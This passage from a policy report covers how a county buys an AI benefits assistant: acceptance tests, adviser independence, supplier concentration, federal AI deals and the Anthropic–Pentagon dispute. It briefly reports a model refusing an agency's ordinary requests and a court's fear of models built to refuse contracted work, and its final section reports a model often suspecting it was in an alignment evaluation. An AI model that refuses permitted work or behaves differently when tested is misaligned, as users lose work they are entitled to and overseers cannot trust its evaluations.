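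The formal rules are following in batches. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Friday Flash 06/26/2026* (2026) lists Part 7 in the first batch, published in June 2026. Part 9 came in the second batch, on 18 September. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) notes that the Part 9 proposal makes no substantive changes to the rules on organisational conflicts. The January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register, which would also move those rules to another part of the regulation, is still pending. On 9 November 2026, an official at the Office of Management and Budget said the rewrite was still under way, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026).

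The county can write both the reserved functions and the bar into its contract with the adviser: "The adviser recommends and the director decides. Neither the adviser nor any company that pays her may supply the assistant, or a major part of it, until the first contract for it has ended." "Any company that pays her" includes the allied developer, which the federal bar does not cover.

### A specification for the benefits assistant

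The adviser should begin by asking the caseworkers what they are afraid of. A useful answer describes what would happen to a resident, such as "A family that qualifies for food assistance does not apply, because the assistant told them they earn too much." An answer like "inaccuracy" is less useful because it leaves out who would lose what.

She then rewrites the fear as a requirement that leaves the method to the vendor: "The assistant states the income limits, documents and deadlines for each benefit correctly."

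The requirement needs a threshold, because no system will be right every time. The adviser can gather the relevant facts. Suppose the pilot showed that staff misstated a rule in 3% of last year's replies and the best product did so in 1% of its answers. A limit of 2% would then improve on the present service, and at least one vendor could probably meet it. She should also tell the director that, at 3,000 questions a month, a 2% limit allows 60 wrong answers, and let him decide whether that is tolerable.

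The next step is the acceptance test, in which the assistant answers 400 real questions that the vendor has not seen, and two caseworkers mark each answer. Someone has to choose how many errors still count as a pass. Chance affects the result, so the table compares two limits: eight errors, which seems the natural choice because it is exactly 2% of 400, and a stricter limit of three.

| True error rate of the product | Chance of passing if the county allows 3 errors | Chance of passing if it allows 8 errors |
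|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 43% | 98% |
| 2% | 4% | 59% |
| 4% | less than 0.1% | 2% |

With a pass mark of eight, the county will usually accept a product whose error rate is at the limit, and it could accept one that is somewhat worse. With a pass mark of three, it will almost certainly reject both, but more often than not it will also reject a product with half the permitted error rate. The adviser can calculate these figures, but not whether it is worse to give residents a poor assistant or to reject a good one and leave them waiting on the phone for another year.

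She can offer the director a larger test, which would reduce both risks. With 1,600 questions and a maximum of 22 errors allowed, a product at the 2% limit would pass only about 4% of the time, and a product at 1% would pass about 94% of the time. At the pace assumed for the pilot, writing correct answers and marking the replies would take about 430 hours instead of 107.

Because the assistant will change after the county accepts it, the specification also needs conditions for suspension. Suppose two caseworkers check 100 random answers each month, which takes them less than seven hours in total, and the county switches the assistant off if six or more misstate a rule. If the assistant's error rate stayed at 2%, there would be a false alarm about once in five years. If an update pushed the rate to 8%, the first monthly check would trigger a suspension about 82% of the time. If the rate rose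 only to 4%, a suspension would take nearly five months on average. If the director finds that too slow, he can pay for larger samples or accept more false alarms.

The specification should also name the person who may switch the assistant off without asking anyone, the web page and phone line that residents will use while it is off, and the official who may switch it back on. Otherwise staff could spend days looking for someone with the authority to act.

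The adviser can treat the county's other fears in the same way:

| Feared harm | Requirement | Threshold | Acceptance test | The county suspends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers get worse advice | The assistant states the rules correctly in both languages | At most 2% of answers wrong in each language | 400 questions in each language, with separate pass marks | Six of the month's 100 Spanish answers are wrong (Spanish service only) |
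| A resident with no food tonight gets only an automatic reply | The assistant passes urgent cases to staff at once | It misses at most 3% of them | 200 messages based on past emergencies, mixed with ordinary questions | A resident comes to harm because the assistant missed an urgent message |
| A stranger reads a neighbour's case file | The assistant can open only the file of the resident who has logged in | No exceptions | A security specialist inspects the access settings, then spends ten days trying to get round them on invented files | Anyone confirms one leak |
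| An update makes the assistant worse | Residents use only releases that the county has approved | No exceptions | The vendor shows that it can restore the previous release within a day | An unapproved release is running |

Every requirement in the specification should prevent a harm that somebody fears. If nobody can name that harm, the adviser should delete the requirement, because it adds to the price and may exclude a good product.

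### Requirements on results and requirements on design

A requirement on results describes what the system must achieve, while a requirement on design describes how the vendor must build it. If the county worries that the assistant will keep quoting last year's income limits, a requirement on design might be "The vendor stores the benefit rules in a searchable database and updates it every night." A requirement on results would be "Within one working day of a rule change, the assistant gives the new rule."

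A vendor could build the database, update it every night and still supply an assistant that quotes the old limit, because the underlying model learned that limit in training. The vendor would have done what the county ordered, so the county would have little ground for complaint. The requirement on results puts this risk on the vendor, who can better prevent the fault. It also allows methods that the adviser has not thought of. Part 7 of the *FAR Overhaul* takes a similar approach by making agency heads responsible for ensuring that the statement of work matches the outcomes they need.

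Design requirements are better for harms that are too rare to measure. The county would need about 300,000 answers without a leak to show that the assistant leaks in fewer than 1 in 100,000, but a specialist could probably check in a few days whether the software lets the assistant open anyone else's file. The requirement on case files in the table therefore describes a design. If a leak happens anyway, though, the vendor can reply that it built what the county asked for, so the county should also keep a warranty against leaks in the contract.

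A careless design requirement can decide the competition before any testing starts. Suppose the county's benefit manual runs to 900 pages, and the adviser writes, "The assistant must be able to read the whole manual in a single request." She has built several good systems that way. Only one of the three bidders uses a model that accepts that much text. The other two search the manual and pass the model only the relevant pages. Their answers may be just as good, but the county would have to reject both products without testing them. If the adviser instead wrote, "The assistant correctly answers at least 98% of a set of questions drawn from every chapter of the manual," all three bidders could try to meet the requirement.

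Other requirements favour a product less obviously. "Replies within 0.8 seconds" may come from one vendor's brochure, even though residents would hardly notice a three-second wait. "Already in use in at least five US counties" favours the vendors that sold first. These requirements sound prudent, and an official without technical training is unlikely to question them.

The director can ask the adviser to note beside each line which harm it prevents and which known products it would exclude. The county can also send the draft to every vendor it knows of on the same day and publish their comments. A vendor that the line about the manual would exclude has every reason to say so. Vendors will also object to lines that are merely demanding, so the director needs to ask whether each objection is to the required method or the required result. If every vendor says it cannot meet a line, the county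 may receive no bids.

### The argument for separating advice from decision

The case for keeping the decision away from the adviser rests on three premises:

1. The buyer has to answer for what the system does, and whoever answers for a decision should make it.
2. Vendors have less to gain from corrupting an adviser than from corrupting a decision-maker.
3. A specification contains choices about values, which technical knowledge cannot settle.

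The county remains accountable. If the assistant turns away families who qualify, they will complain to the welfare office, and voters can remove the county's elected board but not the adviser, whose contract may have ended by then. The objection is that a director who cannot judge what he signs is answering for something he does not control. The adviser and the director can then each blame the other, the adviser by saying the specification was only a recommendation and the director by saying he only followed expert advice.

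They can avoid this if the adviser presents the choices along with the draft. She is responsible for getting the table of pass marks right, while the director is responsible for choosing three errors or eight. If she gives him 60 finished pages that don't show the choices, he becomes responsible for decisions he didn't make.

The premise about corruption depends on how often the director follows the advice, because a director who approves whatever he receives gives little protection. Suppose three equally good bidders each expect a profit of $60,000 from the contract. An adviser who made the decision alone could raise a bidder's chance of winning from one third to certainty, which would be worth up to $40,000 to that bidder. If the director keeps the decision but follows her recommendation nine times in ten, her support is still worth $34,000. If her support raises the bidder's chance only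 to one half, it is worth $10,000.

Separating the specification from the decision may also shift the pressure on the adviser to the drafting stage, where one requirement about the manual can eliminate two bidders. A dishonest adviser would find it safer to write such a requirement than to openly recommend a bad product. The county's best protections are tests that a second person can repeat and the rule that nobody who pays the adviser may supply the system.

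One objection to the premise about values is that technical work is full of value judgments too. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The adviser makes a similar judgment whenever she reports that a product "meets the 2% limit".

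Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave others to act on them. The table of pass marks follows Jeffrey's advice, since it shows the director the probability of each mistake and lets him choose the pass mark. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that settling on a probability is itself a judgment that the evidence is good enough. His objection applies to the table too, because before the adviser could calculate anything, someone had to decide which 400 questions to use and whether an answer that omits a deadline counts as an error. Caseworkers should make as many of these decisions as they can, and the adviser should write down the ones she makes herself.

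A director may also be a poor judge of residents' interests. He might care more about shorter phone queues than about a few families who wrongly believe they do not qualify. This is a reason to ask residents and their advocates about the thresholds before he approves them, but not a reason to let the adviser decide, since nobody chose her to represent the residents.

The premise about values is the strongest because it would hold even if the adviser were perfectly honest and knew everything about AI. Accountability and protection against corruption require a director who can disagree with the adviser.

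### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to belong to whoever has the information. In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project and an agent can advise on it. Some projects would be disastrous, so a principal who cannot tell which ones will not choose at random. If the agent knows which projects are good and the two have similar enough interests, the principal accepts the agent's recommendation.

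Let *E* be the probability that the buyer knows enough to decide a question, and *e* the probability that the adviser does. If whether one knows enough is independent of whether the other does, the buyer really decides a share *E* of the questions. The adviser in effect decides a share (1 − *E*)*e*, those she knows enough to decide and the buyer does not. Nobody on the buyer's side knows enough to decide the remaining share, (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*).

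| | *E* | *e* | The buyer decides | The adviser in effect decides | Nobody on the buyer's side knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained buyer, strong adviser | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10% | 72% | 18% |
| Untrained buyer, weak adviser | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10% | 27% | 63% |
| Buyer with one trained employee, strong adviser | 0.3 | 0.8 | 30% | 56% | 14% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show how little the director's signature may mean. With a strong adviser, he signs every decision but actually makes only one in ten. The adviser's independence matters so much because her interests affect another 72% of the decisions.

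In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens when neither side is informed. But a county that has promised residents an assistant may not be able to wait, so it is likely to accept what the vendor proposes. This example therefore treats the last column as the vendor's share, an assumption that is not in their model. Under this assumption, replacing a strong adviser with a weak one raises the vendor's share from 18% to 63%. The director gains no control, since his share stays at 10%.

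Treating the two probabilities as independent is also a simplification. If the director understands only questions that the adviser also understands, the strong adviser in effect decides 70% of cases, and nobody on the buyer's side knows the answer in 20%.

Federal rules take some account of real authority. Under Part 7 of the *FAR Overhaul*, when an agency submits a statement of work for a service contract, an official must state in writing that the work includes no reserved functions. In assessing this, the official should emphasise how far the work would restrict officials' discretion or responsibility. But the official signs the statement before the adviser starts, when nobody can know how often the agency will simply approve her drafts. The county could count afterwards how many of her recommendations the director changed. If he changed none of 40, she may have been right every time,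 or he may have been unable to tell whether she was right.

### When the official ignores the advice

A director who keeps the decision can also misuse it. Suppose the county board has announced that the assistant will open on 1 July. In June the adviser reports 19 errors in 400 Spanish answers, more than twice as many as the more lenient pass mark allows. The director accepts the system anyway and files the report away.

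The director is sometimes right to depart from the advice. He may know that the state is about to replace the housing scheme that caused most of the errors, or that the phone line will close in August and leave Spanish speakers with nothing. The adviser could easily not know either of these things. The county needs a procedure that lets the director act on such knowledge but makes it awkward for him to ignore a report just because it is inconvenient.

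One remedy is to require the director to give written reasons whenever he departs from a recommendation. He should name the finding, say why he is setting it aside, and say when he will review it. "Having considered all relevant factors" is too vague to be useful. For example, he might write that the assistant will open in English only and that the Spanish service will wait for a new test in September. Having to write down his reasons may lead him to think of this option.

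The adviser could also publish a short dissent, which the county would attach to the public record of the purchase so that residents and board members learn she objected. She should leave out the vendor's trade secrets and any working attacks on the filter. A right to publish also gives her more power than it seems to, because a director who fears a headline may follow all her recommendations, including those about values. The adviser would then hold the real authority again. But an adviser who hopes neighbouring counties will hire her will be tempted to keep her dissent mild.

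A second adviser helps most with questions that the first cannot answer. If each adviser has an 80% chance of knowing the answer and their knowledge is independent, adding the second cuts the share of cases in which nobody on the buyer's side knows from 18% to 3.6%. Two engineers with similar careers will share some blind spots, so the real gain is smaller. The second adviser should see the raw test results before she reads the first adviser's conclusions. The county should decide to hire her before the first report arrives, because otherwise the director can keep looking for an expert who agrees with him. If the two disagree, he may be unable to tell who is right, but he can ask them to name a test that would settle it.

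The most lasting remedy is to have someone on staff who can question the adviser. This person doesn't need to know how to build an AI system. A senior caseworker with some training in statistics and testing could ask why the test has 400 questions, read the ten worst answers, and notice that a line about the manual would exclude two bidders. A small county could share such a person with its neighbours. GSA (2025) lists a policy letter on "inherently governmental and critical functions" among the requirements that the federal rewrite keeps. Under that letter, agencies need enough capable employees of their own to stay in control of work they contract out.

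In Aghion and Tirole's model, training the county's employee can weaken the adviser's incentive to learn. Her knowledge makes a difference only when the county is uninformed, so her reward for learning something is proportional to 1 − *E*. If training raises *E* from 0.1 to 0.3, that reward falls by 22%, and she may study the products less closely. If her chance of knowing the answer fell from 80% to below 74%, the county would face more questions that nobody on its side could answer than it did before the training.

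The effect is probably weaker for an independent adviser than for the agent in the model, who works hard to get a preferred project. The county's adviser earns the same fee whichever product wins, and her contract can specify the tests she must run. But she is still likely to put less care into her reports if the director ignores them. He can keep her interested with little effort by telling her which of her findings changed his mind.

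## When only a few suppliers can meet the specification

Suppose the assistant misstates a benefit rule in 14 of the 400 acceptance questions, and the specification allows three. The director rejects the assistant, and the vendor replies that it has no better version. The specification gives the director the right to reject it, but using that right is practical only if the county has an alternative.

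Suppose the assistant saves the county $200,000 a year and costs $120,000, so the county gains $80,000. The vendor refuses to let the county run its own tests after the sale, a right the county values at $20,000 a year. If a rival product would bring a gain of $70,000 and also include that right, it would be worth $90,000 to the county. The county would do better by switching, so the first vendor has good reason to give in. Without a rival, the county would have to give up $80,000 over a right worth $20,000. The vendor can work this out too, so it will not believe a threat to leave.

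### Developers, cloud hosts and application vendors

Each benefits assistant on the market usually depends on a developer and a cloud company, and there are far fewer of these than there are products. A county that finds a dozen products may therefore overestimate how many suppliers it has.

The developers of frontier models are probably the smallest group of suppliers. GAO cites Stanford researchers who found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before, so universities and public laboratories offer few alternatives. When GSA bought AI models for the whole federal government in August 2025, it reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Department of Defense had chosen four companies a month earlier. These counts don't measure market share, and other companies might have been able to do the work.

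A developer's model may reach a customer through another company's cloud platform, so cloud hosts are a separate layer of suppliers. They also sell many of their own services to federal agencies. According to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, Amazon Web Services offered agencies credits worth up to $1 billion for cloud services and modernisation, and the agency that runs Medicare also buys cloud services from Oracle. A buyer with sensitive data has fewer suppliers to choose from, because it needs a model it likes on a host with the right security approval.

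There are many more application vendors, but many of them rent the same few models. Suppose twelve vendors offer a benefits assistant, and seven use one developer's model, four use a second developer's and one uses a third's. If the first developer won't open its test records to customers' auditors, seven vendors have to refuse the county's request to see them. A fault in that model could also appear in all seven products. The adviser can check for this overlap before the competition by asking every vendor which model it uses and who hosts it.

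### How requirements reduce the number of bidders

Every requirement excludes some suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 0.6 chance of meeting any one requirement, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting three is 0.6³, or about 0.22. On average, a pool of five suppliers would leave about one, and a pool of twenty about four. The averages don't show how often the county would have no real choice, so the table also gives the chance that fewer than two suppliers qualify.

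| Requirements | Of 5 suppliers, how many qualify on average | Chance that fewer than two do | Of 20 suppliers, how many qualify on average | Chance that fewer than two do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 9% | 12.0 | less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 41% | 7.2 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 70% | 4.3 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 87% | 2.6 | 25% |

With three requirements and five suppliers, there is a 30% chance that no supplier qualifies and a 41% chance that exactly one does. In a market of twenty suppliers, the same specification would leave healthy competition.

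Products that share a model may pass or fail together, though. Suppose the twenty products run on five models, four products to each, and the model alone determines whether a product meets the requirements. About four products still qualify on average, but the chance that none does rises from under 1% to 30%. There is also a 41% chance that only one model meets them. The county would then have four bidders competing on price, but a single developer would decide how long the model they all use stays available.

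Real requirements are seldom independent. A supplier that tests its product carefully will tend to meet several of them, so more suppliers remain than the table shows. In the extreme case, where a supplier that meets one requirement meets them all, three of the five would remain.

### What a seller with few rivals can refuse

The terms a buyer most needs for checking safety are also ones that cost the seller money or expose it to embarrassment.

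| What the seller refuses | Reason it may give | What the county loses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by the buyer | Attack tests look like real attacks and may disrupt the service | Evidence about the filter from someone other than the vendor |
| Audit rights | The records contain trade secrets, or belong to the developer | Any check on how the vendor tests and what it deletes |
| A fixed version | Old versions cost money to run and may contain known faults | The assurance that last month's results still apply |
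| Liability | Nobody can guarantee what a model will write | Compensation, and the vendor's own reason to prevent errors |

Some of these reasons are good. A small vendor cannot promise access to another company's records, and a county would not want to stay on a version with a known security flaw. If several vendors bid, the county can test a reason by checking whether a competitor accepts the term, but with only one bidder it has to rely on the adviser's opinion.

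### Near-free models for federal agencies

If size gives a buyer leverage, the US federal government should have plenty. In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov to negotiate technology deals for all agencies. The three developers agreed to supply their models for a year, at prices that FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* lists as between $0.47 and $1 per agency. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. A GSA official put the savings from the AI offers at $1.4 billion and said that prices would "eventually increase".

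The developers had good reason to charge so little, because employees who have spent a year building an assistant into their work are reluctant to change, which strengthens the developer's position when the offer ends. In September 2026 OpenAI replaced its flat fee with charges based on use (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40% discount on use and no minimum purchase. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, describes agencies as struggling with their dependence on promotional prices. She also reports a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that usage charges are hard to predict because vendors do not make clear how they count and bill usage. Google kept its price of $0.47 per agency and extended it to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA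 OneGov deal for Gemini*).

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its staff Anthropic's Claude in December 2025. In October 2026, with the $1 offer about to expire, HHS announced that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition, saying only Claude could meet its needs. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* lists those needs, which include chat, drafting and summarising. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, thought the notice amounted to an admission that HHS depended on Claude. HHS later said the contract was a six-month bridge to a competition. In FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*, Tillipman asked why the department had not prepared for a public end date.

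HHS had alternatives. It had stopped using Claude earlier in the year, when President Trump banned the company's products across the government, and one of its agencies, the Food and Drug Administration, had begun moving a chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini. But HHS had not completed a competition in time. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award. The original $1 offer lasted one year, so an agency on that timetable would have had to start looking for a successor a year before the offer began.

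OneGov is good evidence that a very large buyer can get low prices while several developers want its business. It is weaker evidence of lasting bargaining power, because the developers decided when the low prices would end, though the government still got a discount afterwards.

### The federal AI clause and its critics

GSA also used its position to draft contract terms for many vendors at once. The first draft, from March 2026, would have let the government test systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content, and required vendors to allow use for "any lawful Government purpose", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. After industry objected, GSA held a listening session and published a revised version in June. By July, contractors thought the draft had improved but still wanted changes, according to Robles (2026)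 in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*.

More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that much of the criticism concerned who should be responsible for a model the contractor did not make. Palantir, whose platform can run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how those models behave. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, saying the agency had no authority to impose it across the government. Nvidia argued that the rule would exclude models from companies that publish them for anyone to download, because these companies may have no contract with the government and never see its data, and so could not meet the obligations. A contractors' association added that its members could not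 force commercial developers to disclose a model's intermediate steps.

Each of these objections is reasonable on its own, and the companies know their own contracts better than GSA does. But if neither the platform provider nor the publisher will accept responsibility for the model, the agency bears all the risk, although it knows less about the model than either. The vendor at least chose the model and can charge for taking on the risk.

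GSA kept the clause, including the vendor's responsibility for other companies' models and the government's right to test, but the final version dropped side-by-side access to old and new models. So the largest buyer can impose terms that the industry dislikes, at least on paper. During the consultation, companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts. The clause has been in force for less than two months, so it is too early to tell whether they will.

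### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Sellers also set terms for buyers. Developers publish usage policies that prohibit certain uses of their models, often on safety grounds, and a buyer may want one of those uses.

In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements with four leading AI companies. It could spend up to $200 million under each, though it may spend far less. These were "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from federal purchasing rules. They can suit companies that worry about their intellectual property or do not want to set up special accounts for the government, but GAO has found that they carry a risk of less accountability and transparency.

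Anthropic was one of the four. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The company's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

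The department argued that the government decides how the armed forces operate within the law, that a supplier should have no veto, and that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the department, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

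Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. That day President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. This designation allows the government to exclude a company from defence contracts. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because Hegseth had made it under two laws.

On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She blocked the government-wide ban and struck down the designation under one law, while noting that the department was free to choose its vendors. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected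 the claim of retaliation and found the department's decision reasonable.

The two courts also stressed different facts. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into its models once the department has installed them in a national security system. The appeals judges were more concerned with what the company builds into the models before then. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that its motives did not matter.

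On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In a supporting brief, 17 former officials said they feared that developers would hesitate to set safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably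 take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending in late November.

The dispute is mixed evidence of how much leverage a buyer has. The department had other suppliers and could start removing Claude, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Yet the department kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after announcing the designation, and the government later discussed using the company's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. A supplier can be easy to replace for most tasks but hard to replace for a few. Few other buyers could threaten a supplier with a similar blacklist, and even the Pentagon has had to defend its blacklist in court.

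A county is more likely to run into this kind of conflict by accident. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A county fraud investigator who asks how people forge pay slips could get a similar refusal. The adviser should compare the developer's usage policy with everything the office plans to do, and include a few requests like the investigator's in the pilot.

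### Ways to widen the choice

Counties that buy jointly can ask a vendor for more than one county could alone. Suppose a vendor would have to spend $60,000 to prepare its records for an audit. That could cancel its whole profit on one county's contract, but it comes to $3,000 per county if twenty buy together. Joint buyers can also pool their evidence. If twenty counties of this size all used the same release, they would produce the 300,000 answers needed to support a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 in five months instead of more than eight years. Checking the answers would still take each county 500 hours, at two minutes per answer.

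Patrick Newbold, the chief information officer of the Medicare agency, defended OneGov on similar grounds, asking whether anyone would prefer 50 agencies to negotiate separately for similar services. But a joint purchase leaves all its members dependent on the same contract, with the same expiry date and the same faults. Each member may also add a favourite requirement. If each of twenty suppliers had an independent 0.6 chance of meeting each of five requirements, fewer than two would meet them all on average. Counties that want to keep separate contracts can still share terms, as members of the GovAI Coalition share their FactSheet.

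**Open-weight models** are models whose developers publish the weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers or pay a host to run it. This removes much of the problem with testing and fixed versions, because the buyer can test the model as much as it likes and keep the same version for years, and the developer cannot take the copy away. If the host raises its price, the county can move the same model to another host. Open weights help less with audits, because they do not reveal what the developer trained the model on or which faults it found. They make the liability problem worse, since the publisher of a free model will rarely agree to pay for the model's mistakes.

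Will quotes a letter that more than 230 companies signed in July 2026 in defence of open-weight models. They argued that closed models are not inherently safe and that open ones help customers avoid being tied to one provider. Many signatories, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, have something to gain, but the point about switching is sound. The county can measure whether an open-weight model is good enough for benefit questions. If a vendor offers a product built on one, two caseworkers could mark its answers to the 300 pilot questions in 20 hours. The county would still need somebody to host the model, install security updates and maintain a filter, and few welfare offices can do that themselves.

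Narrowing the intended use is often the cheapest way to get more bidders, and the adviser can do it before the county has spoken to any vendor. Some specifications require a frontier model only because they include more than the buyer needs. Few suppliers can offer an assistant that discusses any subject in 40 languages, but many more can offer one that finds the right passage in the benefit manual, in English or Spanish, and passes everything else to staff. In the table above, the chance that fewer than two of five suppliers can bid falls from 70% to 41% when one of three requirements is dropped. Narrowing the use does not work when the county is buying the system to handle the hard cases.

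**Contracts that allow switching.** Federal guidance tells agencies to include terms against lock-in and to encourage bids that offer portable data and models. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista and Ask Jeeves, two search engines that Google overtook. GSA's own platform, USAi, gives agencies access to several developers' models, and GSA officials test them over time to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. A county can copy this by owning its rule store and test questions and trying a second product on those questions once a year. It also needs to start the next competition early, because a right to leave is of little use without a successor ready, which was HHS's position in October.

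**Declining to buy.** The Army received proposals for targeting software that would have cost around $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. It rejected them and began looking for cheaper licences. The county's equivalent is to keep its phone line and spend the money on another caseworker. Because residents would still wait on hold, this should be a real plan rather than a bluff, with a budget and a named person to carry it out. A director with such a plan can negotiate even with a single bidder.

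### Advising on a single bid

When only one bidder qualifies, the adviser can first find out why by removing the requirements one at a time and counting how many more suppliers would qualify without each one. If a response-time requirement excludes three vendors, the director may decide that residents can wait another two seconds. He will probably keep a requirement that protects case files, even if it excludes the same three.

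She can then reduce the county's risk. If the vendor will not accept liability for leaks, the county can keep the assistant disconnected from case records so that it has no private files to reveal. The assistant would then answer general questions about benefits but not "When will my payment arrive?", so it would be less useful and the county should pay less for it. If the vendor refuses to keep the version fixed, caseworkers can check a sample of answers every week instead of every month, and the county can ask for a discount to cover their time.

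The adviser can also look for concessions that the vendor can easily make. A vendor may refuse to open its records to an auditor but agree to answer the auditor's questions in a meeting, or refuse to keep an old version of its system for a year but agree to 30 days. A vendor that wants to start selling to county governments may accept a one-year contract instead of a three-year one. The adviser can also ask the vendor to let the county share its test results with neighbouring counties, which would help the next buyer.

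Before the talks begin, the adviser should ask the director to write down which refusals by a supplier would end them. Once the board has announced an opening date, he will be more inclined to tolerate any refusal. If he later accepts a product without one of those terms, the adviser can record the requirement he gave up, the harm it was meant to prevent and what the county will do instead. That record is also the best starting point for the next specification, when there may be more bidders.

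## When the adviser knows little about frontier models

Suppose the county's only bidder announces late in the process that its assistant will now run on a frontier model released last month. The vendor passes on the developer's statement that this is its safest model so far, and the director asks the adviser whether that is true. The adviser has no ties to either company and has tested a dozen AI systems for public offices, but she has never worked for a developer and probably doesn't know.

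When an independent adviser knows little about frontier models, her independence is part of the reason, because most people who know a frontier model well have worked for its developer or relied on the developer for access.

### Four gaps in her knowledge

The adviser can ask the model questions through an ordinary customer account, but she can't see what the developer trained it on, which internal tests it failed during development, or why the developer considered the remaining faults acceptable. Published results help only a little. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

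Her skills also go out of date within months. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At that pace, an adviser who last worked closely with frontier models a year ago learned on systems with about a tenth of today's time horizon. The attacks she wrote then to test a filter may now be too easy, and she may not trust the assistant with tasks it has since learned to do well.

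Specialists also struggle to measure what frontier models can do. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, which makes it hard to tell the best models apart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of a model whose time horizon could have been anything from 5 to 66 hours. The director therefore has reason to be suspicious if a county adviser gives a precise figure for what a new model can do.

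Models also change after the adviser has tested them, sometimes without a new version number. Brundage and colleagues list changes to the system around a model that can alter its behaviour, such as a looser filter, a new tool, or different rules for routing requests among several models. A developer may apply such rules only to some users or at certain times of day, so residents who write to the assistant on a busy Monday might get answers from a different model than the one the adviser tested on a quiet Sunday.

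Finally, a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as people intend. This makes a good result weaker evidence about ordinary use, though it doesn't show that the model behaved better than it otherwise would have.

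### Claims she can still judge

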